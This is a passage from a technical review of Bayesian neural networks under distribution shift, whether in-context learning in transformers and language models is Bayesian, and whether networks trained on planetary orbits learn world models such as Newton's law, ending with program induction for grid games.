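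In convolutional networks, EmpCov did little to improve accuracy on brightened or foggy digits, because these corruptions raise the average brightness. Adding a constant $c$ to every pixel shifts a filter's output by $c$ times the sum of its weights. A second prior that pulls this sum towards zero greatly improved accuracy on both corruptions.

EmpCov also didn't help with misleading features. In one test, ten pixels revealed the correct digit during training but not afterwards. The convolutional HMC average scored 64.3% with the ordinary prior and 64.4% with EmpCov, compared with 48.6% for one network and 73.0% for an ensemble. The ten pixels varied a lot in training, so EmpCov constrained their weights only loosely. The background in the water-bird photographs would cause the same problem.

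EmpCov assumes that whatever stayed constant in training is irrelevant. That is sensible for the black border around a digit, but it could be wrong for a network monitoring a machine whose warning light never came on during training. If the light later came on, EmpCov and MAP would both largely ignore it, while the ordinary posterior would react to it at random.

In *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, Slavutsky and Blei (2025) also use a data-dependent prior, but they use it to make the model less certain about inputs far from the training data. Their prior depends on the new inputs as well as the training inputs. To prepare the model, they simulate shifts by drawing small samples from the training set. They report much better uncertainty estimates on artificial and real data. Admitting uncertainty seems the best of these responses to the warning light, but it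 would be needlessly cautious for a digit with a few grey pixels in its border.

### Ensembles, and the cost of exactness

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks that have the same design but start from different random weights and train separately. Wilson and Izmailov regard this as a form of Bayesian model averaging, because the separate runs find different regions of good solutions, whereas many Bayesian methods that need little compute explore only one.

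Each ensemble member is close to a MAP solution, so weight decay has pushed the weights that the training data don't constrain towards zero. The members can rely on different learned features, but they all ignore the black border. Without weight decay, unconstrained weights stay at their initial values, which are usually small. When Izmailov and colleagues started training from larger weights, robustness declined on most corruptions.

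Some other approximations avoid part of the problem because they are inexact. The mean-field method cannot represent a posterior that fixes the sum of two weights and leaves their difference free, so it has to narrow the distribution of each weight, which also narrows that of their difference. But it can reproduce the prior exactly for a pixel that is always black, which may be one reason it did worse than MAP on noisy digits.

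Closer agreement with the exact average therefore does not guarantee better predictions. In the large CIFAR-10 study, Izmailov and colleagues also tried two more advanced versions of Langevin sampling. On corrupted images, these gave the same answer as HMC 80.9% and 79.7% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the basic version, but they were less accurate, scoring 76.4% and 73.4% against the basic version's 78.8%. Lower agreement did not always come with higher accuracy, however, since the single network agreed with HMC least and was also among the least accurate.

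The problem is the prior. Giving the border pixels independent random weights amounts to believing that the border's brightness affects, in some unknown way, which digit an image shows. Exact inference keeps that belief wherever the training data provide no evidence about it, while a cruder method may happen to discard it. MAP does well only because the prior peaks at zero, which happens to be the right weight for irrelevant pixels. If the prior for each of the 100 weights peaked at 0.1 instead, the MAP network's output would shift by 10 under the same corruption.

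Uncertainty about a strange image can be appropriate, and it can help Bayesian neural networks detect unfamiliar inputs. When the CIFAR-10 study used low confidence to detect images of house numbers, HMC ranked a random house number as less familiar than a random CIFAR-10 image 88% of the time, compared with 85% for the ensemble. A specialised detection method reached 99%. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, likewise found that Bayesian scores detected unfamiliar images better than the corresponding ordinary scores when the training set had 5,000 images or fewer. But Izmailov and colleagues argue that a model with good uncertainty estimates should not be almost completely uncertain about an image that is only slightly unusual and still easy to recognise. On impulse noise and pixelation at the highest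 intensity, their HMC average also had worse log loss and calibration than a single network, so better probabilities did not make up for its lower accuracy.

### Later tests, including language models

Recent work still finds benefits from approximate averaging, though they vary with the method and the shift. *Walking on the Fiber* (2025) tested a way to sample networks with less computation. The method's log loss was competitive with that of other methods on digits rotated by up to about 30 degrees, but on only some of the fifteen corruptions of CIFAR-10 images.

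Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, tested nine approximate methods on shifts that arose naturally. They trained networks of two designs to label sleep stages in recordings from ordinary mice, then applied them to five other groups, which included mice from other laboratories, mice with narcolepsy, and rats. They scored the results out of 100, counting each sleep stage equally.

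For one design, the best method raised the score from 89.7 to 91.9 on familiar mice and from 76.0 to 82.5 on the other groups. For the other, the best gains were from 90.5 to 91.9 and from 77.1 to 79.7. Methods that combined separately trained networks did best overall. Rescaling a single network's confidence helped little, so the benefit didn't come only from making the probabilities less extreme. Averaging also made it easier to detect recordings from unfamiliar groups, but not the moments on which human experts disagreed.

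These results are compatible with the failure of HMC, which was not among the nine methods. Several of the methods sample only near a trained solution, where weight decay has already shrunk the unconstrained weights. The evidence is limited to five fairly small groups of animals, and in some of them several conditions changed at once.

For large language models, researchers usually restrict the Bayesian treatment to a small set of added weights. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) does this during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task. The researchers fine-tuned models on one set of science questions, then tested them on two similar sets and on questions about computer science, engineering, law and health. Their method was the most accurate on five of these six. A rival method that adds uncertainty only after training was better calibrated on the original questions and the two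 similar sets, but *Bayesian-LoRA* was better calibrated on three of the four more distant subjects.

Good calibration close to the training data was therefore a poor guide to calibration further away. Even the better method's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 16.5 percentage points on the law questions. Both methods are also only approximations. Sampling that took 60 million passes through the data for a small image network is hardly feasible for a language model, so it is unclear whether a more exact posterior would narrow or widen the gap between confidence and accuracy.

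## Few or many training tasks: an experiment with linear regression

Meta-training pushes a network towards a mixture over its training tasks, so a perfectly trained network would give no weight to any other task. But real networks sometimes handle new tasks well. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) investigated when this happens, using tasks simple enough for the researchers to calculate the best possible predictions.

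Each task was a linear rule, which for a single input is $y = wx$ plus some noise, where $w$ is the slope. A transformer read pairs of inputs and outputs from one rule and had to predict each output from the pairs before it. The researchers fixed a set of $M$ rules, trained the transformer only on those, and tested it on rules it had never seen.

### A new slope between two old ones

They compared the network with two Bayesian predictors. The memorising predictor has a prior that gives equal weight to the $M$ training rules and none to anything else. It estimates the slope as

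$$\hat w=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M}e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}\,w_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{M}e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}},$$

where $E_i$ is the total squared error of rule $i$ on the examples so far and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. Ridge regression has a prior over all slopes, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The researchers drew the training rules from this same curve. With one input, the ridge estimate is

$$\hat w=\frac{\sum xy}{\sum x^2+\sigma^2},$$

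which is ordinary line fitting with a slight pull towards zero.

Suppose the training slopes are 1 and 3, the new slope is 2, and the noise has variance 0.25. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every example have $x=1$, so every output would be 2 without noise. The first three outputs are 2.2, 1.9 and 2.3.

| Examples seen | Latest output | Memorising predictor's weight on slope 3 | Memorising predictor's estimate | Ridge estimate |
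|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 0.83 | 2.66 | 1.76 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 0.69 | 2.38 | 1.82 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 0.96 | 2.92 | 1.97 |

The memorising predictor starts with the right slope only because 2 happens to be the average of 1 and 3. It then gets worse as it sees more examples. Slopes 1 and 3 fit a noiseless line of slope 2 equally badly, so only the noise makes one fit better than the other. After 16 examples, the noise typically makes the odds about nine million to one in favour of one of them. The memorising predictor then puts almost all its weight on a slope that is off by 1, while the ridge estimate is typically off by about 0.13.

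On a training rule, the memorising predictor does better than ridge. If the true slope is 3 and the first output is 3.0, it estimates 2.999, while ridge estimates 2.4. No predictor has a lower average squared error on the training rules than the memorising predictor, so training favours it.

### From recalling rules to fitting new ones

The rules in the main experiment had eight inputs, each with its own slope, and the network received up to 16 examples of a rule. The main network had eight layers and trained on 128 million sequences.

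With up to about 64 training rules, the network's errors closely matched those of the memorising predictor. The network was close to optimal on its training rules but poor on new ones. With more training rules, it began to beat the memorising predictor on new rules, and with tens of thousands it did about as well as ridge regression.

To locate the change more exactly, the researchers increased the number of training sequences without adding any rules. With up to 16,384 rules, the extra training made the network more like the memorising predictor, as one would expect, but with 32,768 or more it moved the network closer to ridge. The threshold was the same whether they used larger batches or more training steps.

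Even at 32,768 rules, the memorising predictor was much worse than ridge on new rules, so the rules did not fill the space densely enough for the two predictors to agree, which could have explained the result. The researchers also tested whether the network might have memorised the rules imprecisely. They blurred the memorising predictor's prior, replacing each rule with a small cloud of similar rules, and chose the amount of blur that worked best on new rules. From 8,192 rules onwards, the network still did better than this blurred predictor.

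They also tested rules midway between two training rules, like slope 2 in the example. A network trained on 32 rules did as badly on these as the memorising predictor. One trained on 1,024 rules did better, and one trained on 32,768 matched ridge regression.

The threshold rose only moderately as the rules became more complicated, from roughly 16,000 rules for 8 inputs to 33,000 for 16 and 66,000 for 32. By contrast, the number of rules needed to fill the space grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

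Model size and regularisation also affected the threshold. A smaller, four-layer network switched to ridge between 2,048 and 4,096 rules, though it was less accurate overall. Making this network deeper or wider raised its threshold, but widening the larger network had no effect. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold but moved predictions further from ridge. A network with more capacity may therefore need more varied tasks before it stops memorising them.

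Above the threshold, the network handles new tasks because it departs from the memorising predictor, which is optimal for its training tasks. Its training loss is therefore higher than it could be, and reaching the lowest possible loss would have made it worse on new tasks. Li and Teng's theorems give no guarantee for tasks that never occurred in training, so they are consistent with this success but do not explain it. Below the threshold, training on more examples of the same few tasks makes the network worse at new ones.

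The new rules were not very different from the training rules, since both came from the same bell curve. When the researchers instead drew the slopes from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, the threshold stayed in the same range. Above the threshold, the network approached the best predictor for that distribution. A built-in preference for ridge regression would not explain this, so the network had apparently learned what the training rules had in common.

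### Fit against complexity

A program for the memorising predictor must contain every training rule. At 8 bits per slope, 32,768 rules with eight slopes each take about 2.1 million bits. A program for ridge regression is short, and its length doesn't depend on the number of rules. Since networks tend to learn simple functions, they may learn ridge first and memorise the rules only if doing so reduces the loss enough.

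Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, observed this order during training. By the end of training, their two-layer transformer had memorised the rules if there were 128 or fewer, and approximated ridge if there were 362 or more. With 16 to 128 rules, its error on new rules first fell towards ridge's, then rose again as the network specialised. A network that handles new tasks well partway through training may lose this ability later.

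Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned the trade-off into a formula. They treat training as a Bayesian choice between memorising and a general strategy such as ridge, with log odds in favour of memorising of

$$\eta=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\Delta K^{\beta}.$$

Here $N$ is the amount of training and $\Delta L$ is the memorising predictor's advantage in average loss on the training tasks. The last term penalises the memorising predictor for its extra complexity, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data for each predictor. They fitted the constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to the network's behaviour. The formula forecasts the network's output as an average of the two predictors' outputs, with weight $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$ on the memorising one.

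At $\eta=0$ the two have equal weight. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1/2, and extra rules cut the loss advantage to a tenth and double the complexity penalty. The network then needs 400 times as much training to reach $\eta=0$. A threshold can therefore appear simply because training stops too soon.

With three constants for each group of eleven training runs, the formula accounted for 97% of the variation in the networks' outputs on linear regression. It also worked well on two other kinds of task, estimating the contents of urns and classifying items, but in three classification conditions it matched well only after the researchers multiplied the code size of the general predictor by five. Wider networks had a smaller $\beta$, and so a weaker penalty on complexity. This agrees with the higher thresholds Raventós and colleagues found when they enlarged their small network.

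The two groups disagree about what would happen with unlimited training. Raventós and colleagues claim that a network above the threshold only gets closer to ridge, and quadrupling the training of their small network did not change its threshold. Wurgaft and colleagues found that their networks above the threshold were approaching both predictors, and the memorising one faster. Both measurements can be correct, but we can only extrapolate whether such a network would eventually turn away from ridge. The theory that Carroll and colleagues use also implies that it should, but their own networks never did. They suggest that too little training or limited capacity might explain this, and leave the question open.

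They also disagree about what "Bayesian" means. Raventós and colleagues call the behaviour above the threshold non-Bayesian because it is not optimal for the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues consider it approximately Bayesian for a learner whose prior favours simple strategies. *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026) describes the result more neutrally, as evidence that task diversity determines which prior a network follows. The broader use of the word could become meaningless, since almost any behaviour can be justified by choosing a suitable prior. Wurgaft and colleagues avoid this by fixing the form of the prior and testing the formula on training runs they had not used to fit it.

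### Whether in-context learning is Bayesian

If every training sequence comes from a newly drawn source, the network has no fixed list of tasks to memorise. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained small transformers this way and used the exact Bayesian predictor to forecast the transformers' errors. In one experiment, each of 64 symbols stood for a pair of coordinates that changed independently. For the test, they shuffled the symbols' labels, so the coordinates were no longer independent.

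A Bayesian whose prior contains only independent coordinates can never fully adapt to this. For one type of source, Feder and Urbanke calculated that its loss would stay 2.237 bits per symbol above the loss of a predictor that knew the source. After 1,024 symbols, the transformer's extra loss was 2.309 bits and the exact Bayesian's was 2.299, so the transformer failed outside its training family almost exactly as the Bayesian did. The networks of Raventós and colleagues could handle new rules because those rules belonged to the family the networks had learned.

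*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) also found that a transformer's predictions generally moved closer to the exact Bayesian ones with more training prompts and longer inputs. Nobody can calculate the exact mixture for a language model's training text, so researchers have to test such models indirectly.

One test uses the rule, explained earlier, that a Bayesian's probabilities do not drift on average. A Bayesian who has seen 50 tosses of a coin must give heads the same probability on toss 75 as on toss 51. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, showed 50 tosses to Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models, had them generate continuations, and checked for drift.

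Most models passed on continuations of 25 tosses, with GPT-4 the main exception. Violations were more common over 100 tosses. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 deviated in other settings. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. They warn against using a model to fill in the missing patients in a half-finished clinical trial, for example, because the result could depend on the order in which the model does so.

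This is a strict test, because small errors accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, 22% of its 25-step continuations and 63% of its 100-step continuations will contain an error. Falck and colleagues tried to allow for this by limiting the length of the continuations and removing outliers. *Position* (2025) found that even networks trained specifically for Bayesian prediction break the rule slightly in the first few steps but satisfy it afterwards.

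*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) argues that a model whose predictions depend on the order of the examples cannot be exactly Bayesian, but its total log loss can still be close to a Bayesian's. For someone using the model, the size and source of its errors then matter more than whether it is exactly Bayesian. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) attributes most of the error to the prior. The language models it tested started with biased expectations about coins but updated them roughly as Bayes' rule requires.

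More recent results are less favourable. *BayesBench* (2026) gave models 100 coin tosses one at a time and compared their predictions with those of a Bayesian that starts with every bias equally likely. After seven heads in ten tosses, this Bayesian gives heads a probability of 8/12, or about 0.67. The models' probabilities usually moved in the right direction, but smaller models often stayed too close to one half and larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 1.

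The larger models' overconfidence could come from faulty updating or from a prior that leaves out moderately biased coins. Suppose a Bayesian considers only the two bent coins from the earlier example, which land heads 10% and 90% of the time. If the actual coin lands heads 75% of the time, this Bayesian will eventually settle on 90%, even though it applies Bayes' rule perfectly. The memorising predictor similarly moved towards slope 3 when the true slope was 2.

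## Planetary orbits: accurate predictions without the law of gravity

The experiments with coins and linear rules mostly tested whether a network could predict more data of the same kind. A network can do that without learning anything that would help with a different question about the same environment. Astronomy provides a famous example. In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and his rules predicted planets' positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later derived those ellipses from a law of gravity,

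$$F = G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2},$$

where $F$ is the force between two bodies, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Newton's law also gives the force on a planet and helps to explain the path of a thrown stone, which Kepler's rules do not cover.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer would take the same step from orbits to gravity. They looked for a world model, an account of how the environment works that a learner can use for many tasks.

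### From positions to forces

The researchers simulated ten million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions for new solar systems were very accurate. Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that a planet stays where it is.

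They then fine-tuned the network to output the force on each planet in our own solar system, supplying the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor. A much simpler method, given labels chosen in the same way, did well by averaging the forces at the two labelled points with the most similar masses, relative positions and velocities. Vafa and colleagues call this method an oracle because it receives the true masses and velocities, which the transformer has to work out from coordinates.

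In a larger test with about 10,000 solar systems, the researchers fitted formulas to the predicted forces using symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that matches the data. Five samples of the transformer's predictions gave five different formulas, including

$$F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))\qquad\text{and}\qquad F\propto\sin\!\left(r+8569.2+\tfrac1{m_1}\right).$$

The first does not depend on distance. The oracle's predictions gave Newton's law all five times. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it applied a different law to each sample. But the samples were random draws from one test set, so a safer conclusion may be that the transformer's predictions follow no simple law.

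A planet's path barely depends on its own mass, because a heavier planet feels a stronger pull but is also harder to accelerate. The force on a light planet therefore can't be worked out from its path alone, so one could object that the task is unfair. To address this, the researchers rescaled the forces in each sequence of the first test so that the largest was 1. In the second test, they supplied two true forces from each test orbit, which is enough to work out the others for anyone who knows the law. For example, if the force is 8 units at distance 1, it must be 2 units at distance 2, whatever the masses. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion does reveal the masses. The formula that fitted its predictions, $F\propto m_1e^{-r}$, was still wrong.

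### The inductive-bias probe

A learner with the right world model should find other quantities easy to predict besides forces. The researchers' more general test, the inductive-bias probe, uses many invented quantities. A proposed world model assigns each input $x$ to a state $\phi(x)$. The probe fine-tunes the network on a small dataset whose labels depend only on the state, records the network's predictions for other inputs, and repeats this with many such datasets.

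Suppose someone walks along a line of five positions, starting at position 1. The sequences "right, right, left" and "stay, right, stay" both end at position 2. If the labels depend only on position, a learner that keeps track of position will give both sequences the same label, even if it has never seen a label for either. When there are finitely many states and two possible labels, the probe measures

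$$\text{R-IB}=\Pr\bigl[\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\mid\phi(x)=\phi(x')\bigr],$$

$$\text{D-IB}=1-\Pr\bigl[\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\mid\phi(x)\ne\phi(x')\bigr],$$

where $\hat m_D$ is the network after fine-tuning on dataset $D$. The first score is high if the network treats inputs in the same state alike, and the second is high if it distinguishes inputs in different states. A network that always gives the same answer does perfectly on the first and fails the second. The researchers rescale both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The probe does not require a correct label for a state that the dataset leaves out, only labels that are consistent with the proposed states.

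States in the orbit experiment are continuous, so the researchers took pairs of inputs and compared how similar the transformer's predictions were with how similar an oracle's were. They used 100 datasets of 100 examples each. The transformer often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

They also tested networks that had learned to predict legal moves on the five-position line and in the board game Othello, where the state is the arrangement of pieces on the board. The networks' top predictions were legal every time on the line and more than 99% of the time in Othello, but their probe scores were much lower:

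| Network | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Transformer without earlier training | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

A network fine-tuned to draw the Othello board often drew a wrong board that allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one. Networks were also more likely to confuse two states with the same legal moves. This is a natural result of training on moves, because the board affects the loss at each step only through the moves that can follow.

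A network with low probe scores can still have learned something useful about the board. After fine-tuning to identify which player had more pieces, the transformer with earlier training was right 96% of the time and the one without it 75%, although the first had no better probe scores. Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better probe scores also did better on such tasks, but they give the correlations without their signs. When the ratio they define, R-IB/(1 − D-IB), is calculated from their published figures, its correlations with accuracy are negative, largely because an untrained recurrent network has by far the highest ratio. The probe therefore gives direct evidence about how a network extrapolates from a few examples, but whether its scores predict performance after more training is less clear.

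The researchers also tested three general language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). For each of five solar systems, a model received 450 positions and the size of the force at ten of them. The prompt described a planet orbiting the sun but called the forces only "outcomes". Within one system, force times squared distance is constant, so one known force was enough to calculate the rest. Most of the predictions were poor, even though the models had trained on large amounts of text about physics. The test was small and used models from 2025, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

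### Changing what the network can see

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to choices about how the network receives its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own randomly initialised code. At the start of training, the codes for neighbouring bins were therefore no more alike than those for distant ones, and the network had to learn the layout of space from examples. After training, a linear formula could recover positions from the codes only roughly, accounting for 86% of the variation. Without accurate positions, the network could hardly compute distances, let alone forces.

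In a simpler test with sine waves, the remaining error in the learned map was roughly proportional to $V^{1.33}/D^{1.15}$, where $V$ is the number of bins and $D$ is the amount of data. Doubling the number of bins therefore required about 2.2 times as much data to keep the error the same.

Using plain numbers as coordinates avoids this problem, but errors then build up when the network predicts many steps ahead. Each slightly wrong prediction becomes input for the next, until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Vafa and colleagues had also found that plain coordinates worked less well than bins. Liu and colleagues fixed the build-up of errors by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to recover from small errors. With the right amount of noise, plain coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every dataset size they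 tried.

The network still did not learn Newton's law. Given 100 past positions, it represented the shape and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2\approx0.998$, where 1 means that a linear formula recovers the quantity exactly) and the force less well (about 0.9). When Liu and colleagues gave it only the last two positions, it represented the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (0.9).

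A short calculation shows why two positions make the force useful. For a small time step $\Delta t$, Newton's laws give approximately

$$\vec r_{t+1}\approx 2\vec r_t-\vec r_{t-1}-\frac{GM\,\vec r_t}{|\vec r_t|^3}\,\Delta t^2,$$

where $\vec r_t$ is the planet's position relative to the star and $M$ is the star's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the pull towards the star. Take a circular orbit of radius 1 with $GM=1$ and $\Delta t=0.2$, the time step in these simulations. From the positions (0.980, −0.199) and (1, 0), a straight line leads to (1.020, 0.199). The pull moves this 0.04 towards the star, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places. A network that sees only two positions has no earlier curve to continue, so it needs something equivalent to the last term.

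This is good evidence that the bias came from the design as well as the data, since the same kind of network represented ellipses or forces depending on how many past positions it could use. But limiting the network to two positions is not a general method for discovering laws. Two is the right number because Newton's laws determine the future from position and velocity, so choosing it requires already knowing part of the answer. The star's mass was also the same in every simulation. If it varied, as in Vafa and colleagues' data, the network could not infer it from two positions, because measuring an acceleration takes at least three.

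Networks with longer histories also predicted better, since fitting an ellipse to many points averages out noise. Someone who chose a design by its prediction error would therefore have chosen Kepler's method over Newton's. Liu and colleagues expect the Newtonian network to do better far outside its training data, but they describe this as speculation. They showed that a linear formula can recover the force from the network's internal values, but they didn't apply the inductive-bias probe, so they haven't shown that the network would use the force in a new task.

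The two kinds of test can disagree because fine-tuning changes the network. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) argues that "invasive adaptation" can corrupt a network's existing representation of physics. If so, a poor result after fine-tuning does not prove that the original network lacked a correct one. But the network's behaviour after fine-tuning is what matters to someone who intends to adapt it to new tasks.

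### What choices reveal about causes

Results from a separate line of research appear to support the opposite conclusion. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that does well under enough changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. A causal model records which variables affect which others and with what probabilities, so it also predicts what happens when someone intervenes to set a variable.

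The theorem concerns an agent that makes one decision and receives a payoff. Its decision must not affect the variables that determine the payoff, as when a classifier labels an image without changing it. The task must also be one where no single decision is best in all circumstances. The agent must choose well after every change in a large set, including changes that fix any variable or shift its value, and random mixtures of these changes. Someone tells the agent what has changed, so it only has to work out the consequences. Except in finely tuned cases, an observer who knows the payoffs then needs only the agent's choices to reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects the payoff.

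Suppose an agent bets on whether a lamp is on, and a correct bet pays 1. In its training data, the lamp is usually on when a certain switch is on. The switch might control the lamp, or a light sensor might turn the switch on whenever the lamp is lit. To find out what the agent knows, we tell it that with probability $q$ we will set the switch to on and leave the lamp alone, and otherwise we will force the lamp off. If setting the switch to on lights the lamp with probability $p$, the lamp will be on with probability $qp$. The agent should bet that the lamp is on when $qp$ is above one half, and that it is off when $qp$ is below one half.

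We now lower $q$ from 1 until the bet changes. If it changes at $q=0.625$, then $p=1/(2\times0.625)=0.8$. A similar series of bets with the switch set to off might give $p=0.1$. Because these probabilities differ, the switch affects the lamp. If both were 0.8, the switch would not affect the lamp, however strongly the switch and lamp were correlated in training. The full proof works backwards from the payoff in this way, one variable at a time.

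The agent need not be perfect. If it may lose up to 0.05 per bet relative to the best choice, it could switch bets at any $q$ between 0.594 and 0.656, which puts $p$ between about 0.76 and 0.84. In general, the error in the reconstructed model grows in proportion to the loss when the loss is small. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to choose well after such changes.

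### What long-term goals reveal

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for agents that pursue many goals in one environment. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and rules that don't change. They also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other.

Suppose that pressing a button opens a hatch with probability 0.3. We ask a robot to press the button 50 times, returning to it after each press, and to achieve one of two results: the hatch opens at most $k$ times, or more than $k$ times. The robot's first action commits it to one of these. The best choice is "more than $k$" for every $k$ up to 14, and "at most $k$" from 15 onwards. We can infer from the change at 15 that the robot acts as if the probability were about 15/50, or 0.3.

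Let $n$ be the largest number of successive subgoals that the agent can handle, and suppose that its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. The error in the estimate $\hat P$ of a true probability $P$ then satisfies

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The 50 presses count as 101 subgoals. With $\delta=0.1$, the error for the hatch is at most about 0.07. An agent that can handle 100 times as many subgoals must be about ten times as accurate. But for an event with a probability of 0.001, the limit on the error at 101 subgoals is about 0.005, nearly five times the probability. The agent could therefore meet the standard while knowing almost nothing about rare events, some of which may matter a great deal.

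Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that cares only about the next step doesn't need to know the probabilities, only which action is most likely to work. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the researchers could still recover an accurate model as long as the agents did well on average.

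These theorems show that the agent's choices contain the information, not that the agent consults a model when it plans. Richens and colleagues also point out that an agent needs more knowledge to cope with new environments than to pursue new goals in a familiar one. For example, if two variables change together at each step, an agent may be able to plan perfectly without knowing which causes the other, but it needs to know this once someone intervenes on one of them.

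### Why both results can be true

The orbit experiment does not contradict the theorems, because the transformer was not tested under the changes they require. It predicted positions in new solar systems, but these came from the same simulation as the training data. Vafa and colleagues generated the orbits by solving Kepler's equation and left out the pull between planets. Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law therefore agree on every training example, just as $f_1$ and $f_2$ agree on the three observations in the modulo-19 example.

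A collision would distinguish a predictor that fits one ellipse to a planet's whole history from one that uses Newton's law. If a comet hit the planet and changed its velocity, the first predictor would combine points from two different orbits, and its forecasts would go wrong. The second would need only the planet's new position and velocity. Doubling the star's mass halfway through would be a harder test, because Newton's law helps only a predictor that is given the new mass or can infer it from the motion. To handle all such changes well, a predictor would need to represent how mass, distance and motion are related, whether or not its designers had built that in.

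The theorems do not show how to train such a predictor. Richens and Everitt note that if the training data do not determine whether the switch controls the lamp, no method can guarantee good bets after both kinds of intervention without further assumptions. Training on more varied interventions would supply some of the missing evidence. Liu and colleagues' restriction to two positions is an assumption that takes the place of such evidence. Vafa and colleagues mention earlier work with a stronger assumption, in which researchers built Newton's laws of motion into a network, which then recovered the law of gravity from orbits.

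Testing also cannot confirm that an agent will do well under every change the theorem covers. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) observes that general agents are not equally good at everything, so it looks for guarantees about one transition at a time, using only goals that depend on that transition. A robot might then demonstrate an accurate model of the hatch without being competent at anything else.

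The theorems can also help to find a robot's weaknesses. If the probability recovered from the robot's choices differs from the true probability by more than the bound allows, the robot must fall short of the assumed standard on at least one of the goals used to recover that probability. An engineer who can measure how often the hatch opens could therefore detect the problem from the robot's first actions, without waiting for it to fail.

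## World models written as programs, and the ARC-AGI-3 games

The transformer in the orbit experiment kept what it had learned about planets in its weights, so researchers had to infer its world model from its predictions. A learner can instead write its world model as a program. People can then read the model, and a computer can run it to check it against past observations or try out a plan. Program induction, the search for such a program, resembles Solomonoff induction more closely than prediction trees or neural networks do, although it usually ends with one program, while Solomonoff induction weighs all possible programs.

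### Fit plus length

Give each program $p$ of length $\ell(p)$ bits its weight in Solomonoff's prior, $2^{-\ell(p)}$, and let $p(D)$ be the probability that it gives the observations $D$. Up to a constant, minus the logarithm of its posterior weight is then a score to minimise:

$$\text{score}(p)=\ell(p)-\log_2 p(D).$$

The first term is the program's length and the second is its log loss. Each extra bit in the score halves the program's posterior weight.

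In a hypothetical grid game, the player starts in column 2, with a block just to the right in column 3. The learner presses the right arrow key three times, and each time the player and the block move one column right. Here are four possible programs for the block, with invented lengths.

| Program | Rule for the block | Length | Log loss | Score | If the player moves left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
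| Copy | Makes the same move as the player | 30 | 0 | 30 | Block moves left |
| Push | Moves only when the player steps into it | 36 | 0 | 36 | Block stays |
| Random | Moves in one of four directions or stays, with equal chances | 32 | 7.0 | 39.0 | Any of the five |
| List | Repeats the three recorded moves | 50 | 0 | 50 | No prediction |

Copy has about 98% of the posterior weight and Push has 1.5%. Pressing right again would not change the ratio between them, because both predict the same result. They predict different results for pressing left. If the player steps back and the block stays where it is, Copy's prediction is wrong, Random's score rises to 41.3, and Push has more than 97% of the weight.

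The choice of program also determines the plan. Suppose the player, now in column 5, wins by returning the block from column 6 to column 3. Under Copy, pressing left three times is enough. Under Push, the player has to walk round the block and push it back, which takes seven moves. An agent that tries the shorter plan will see it fail at the first press, so carrying out a plan also tests the program it was based on.

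Finding the programs is much harder than scoring them. A search in order of length would take a long time to reach even Push, because there are about 69 billion strings of 36 bits. The rules of a real game need a far longer program.

### From pen strokes to Python

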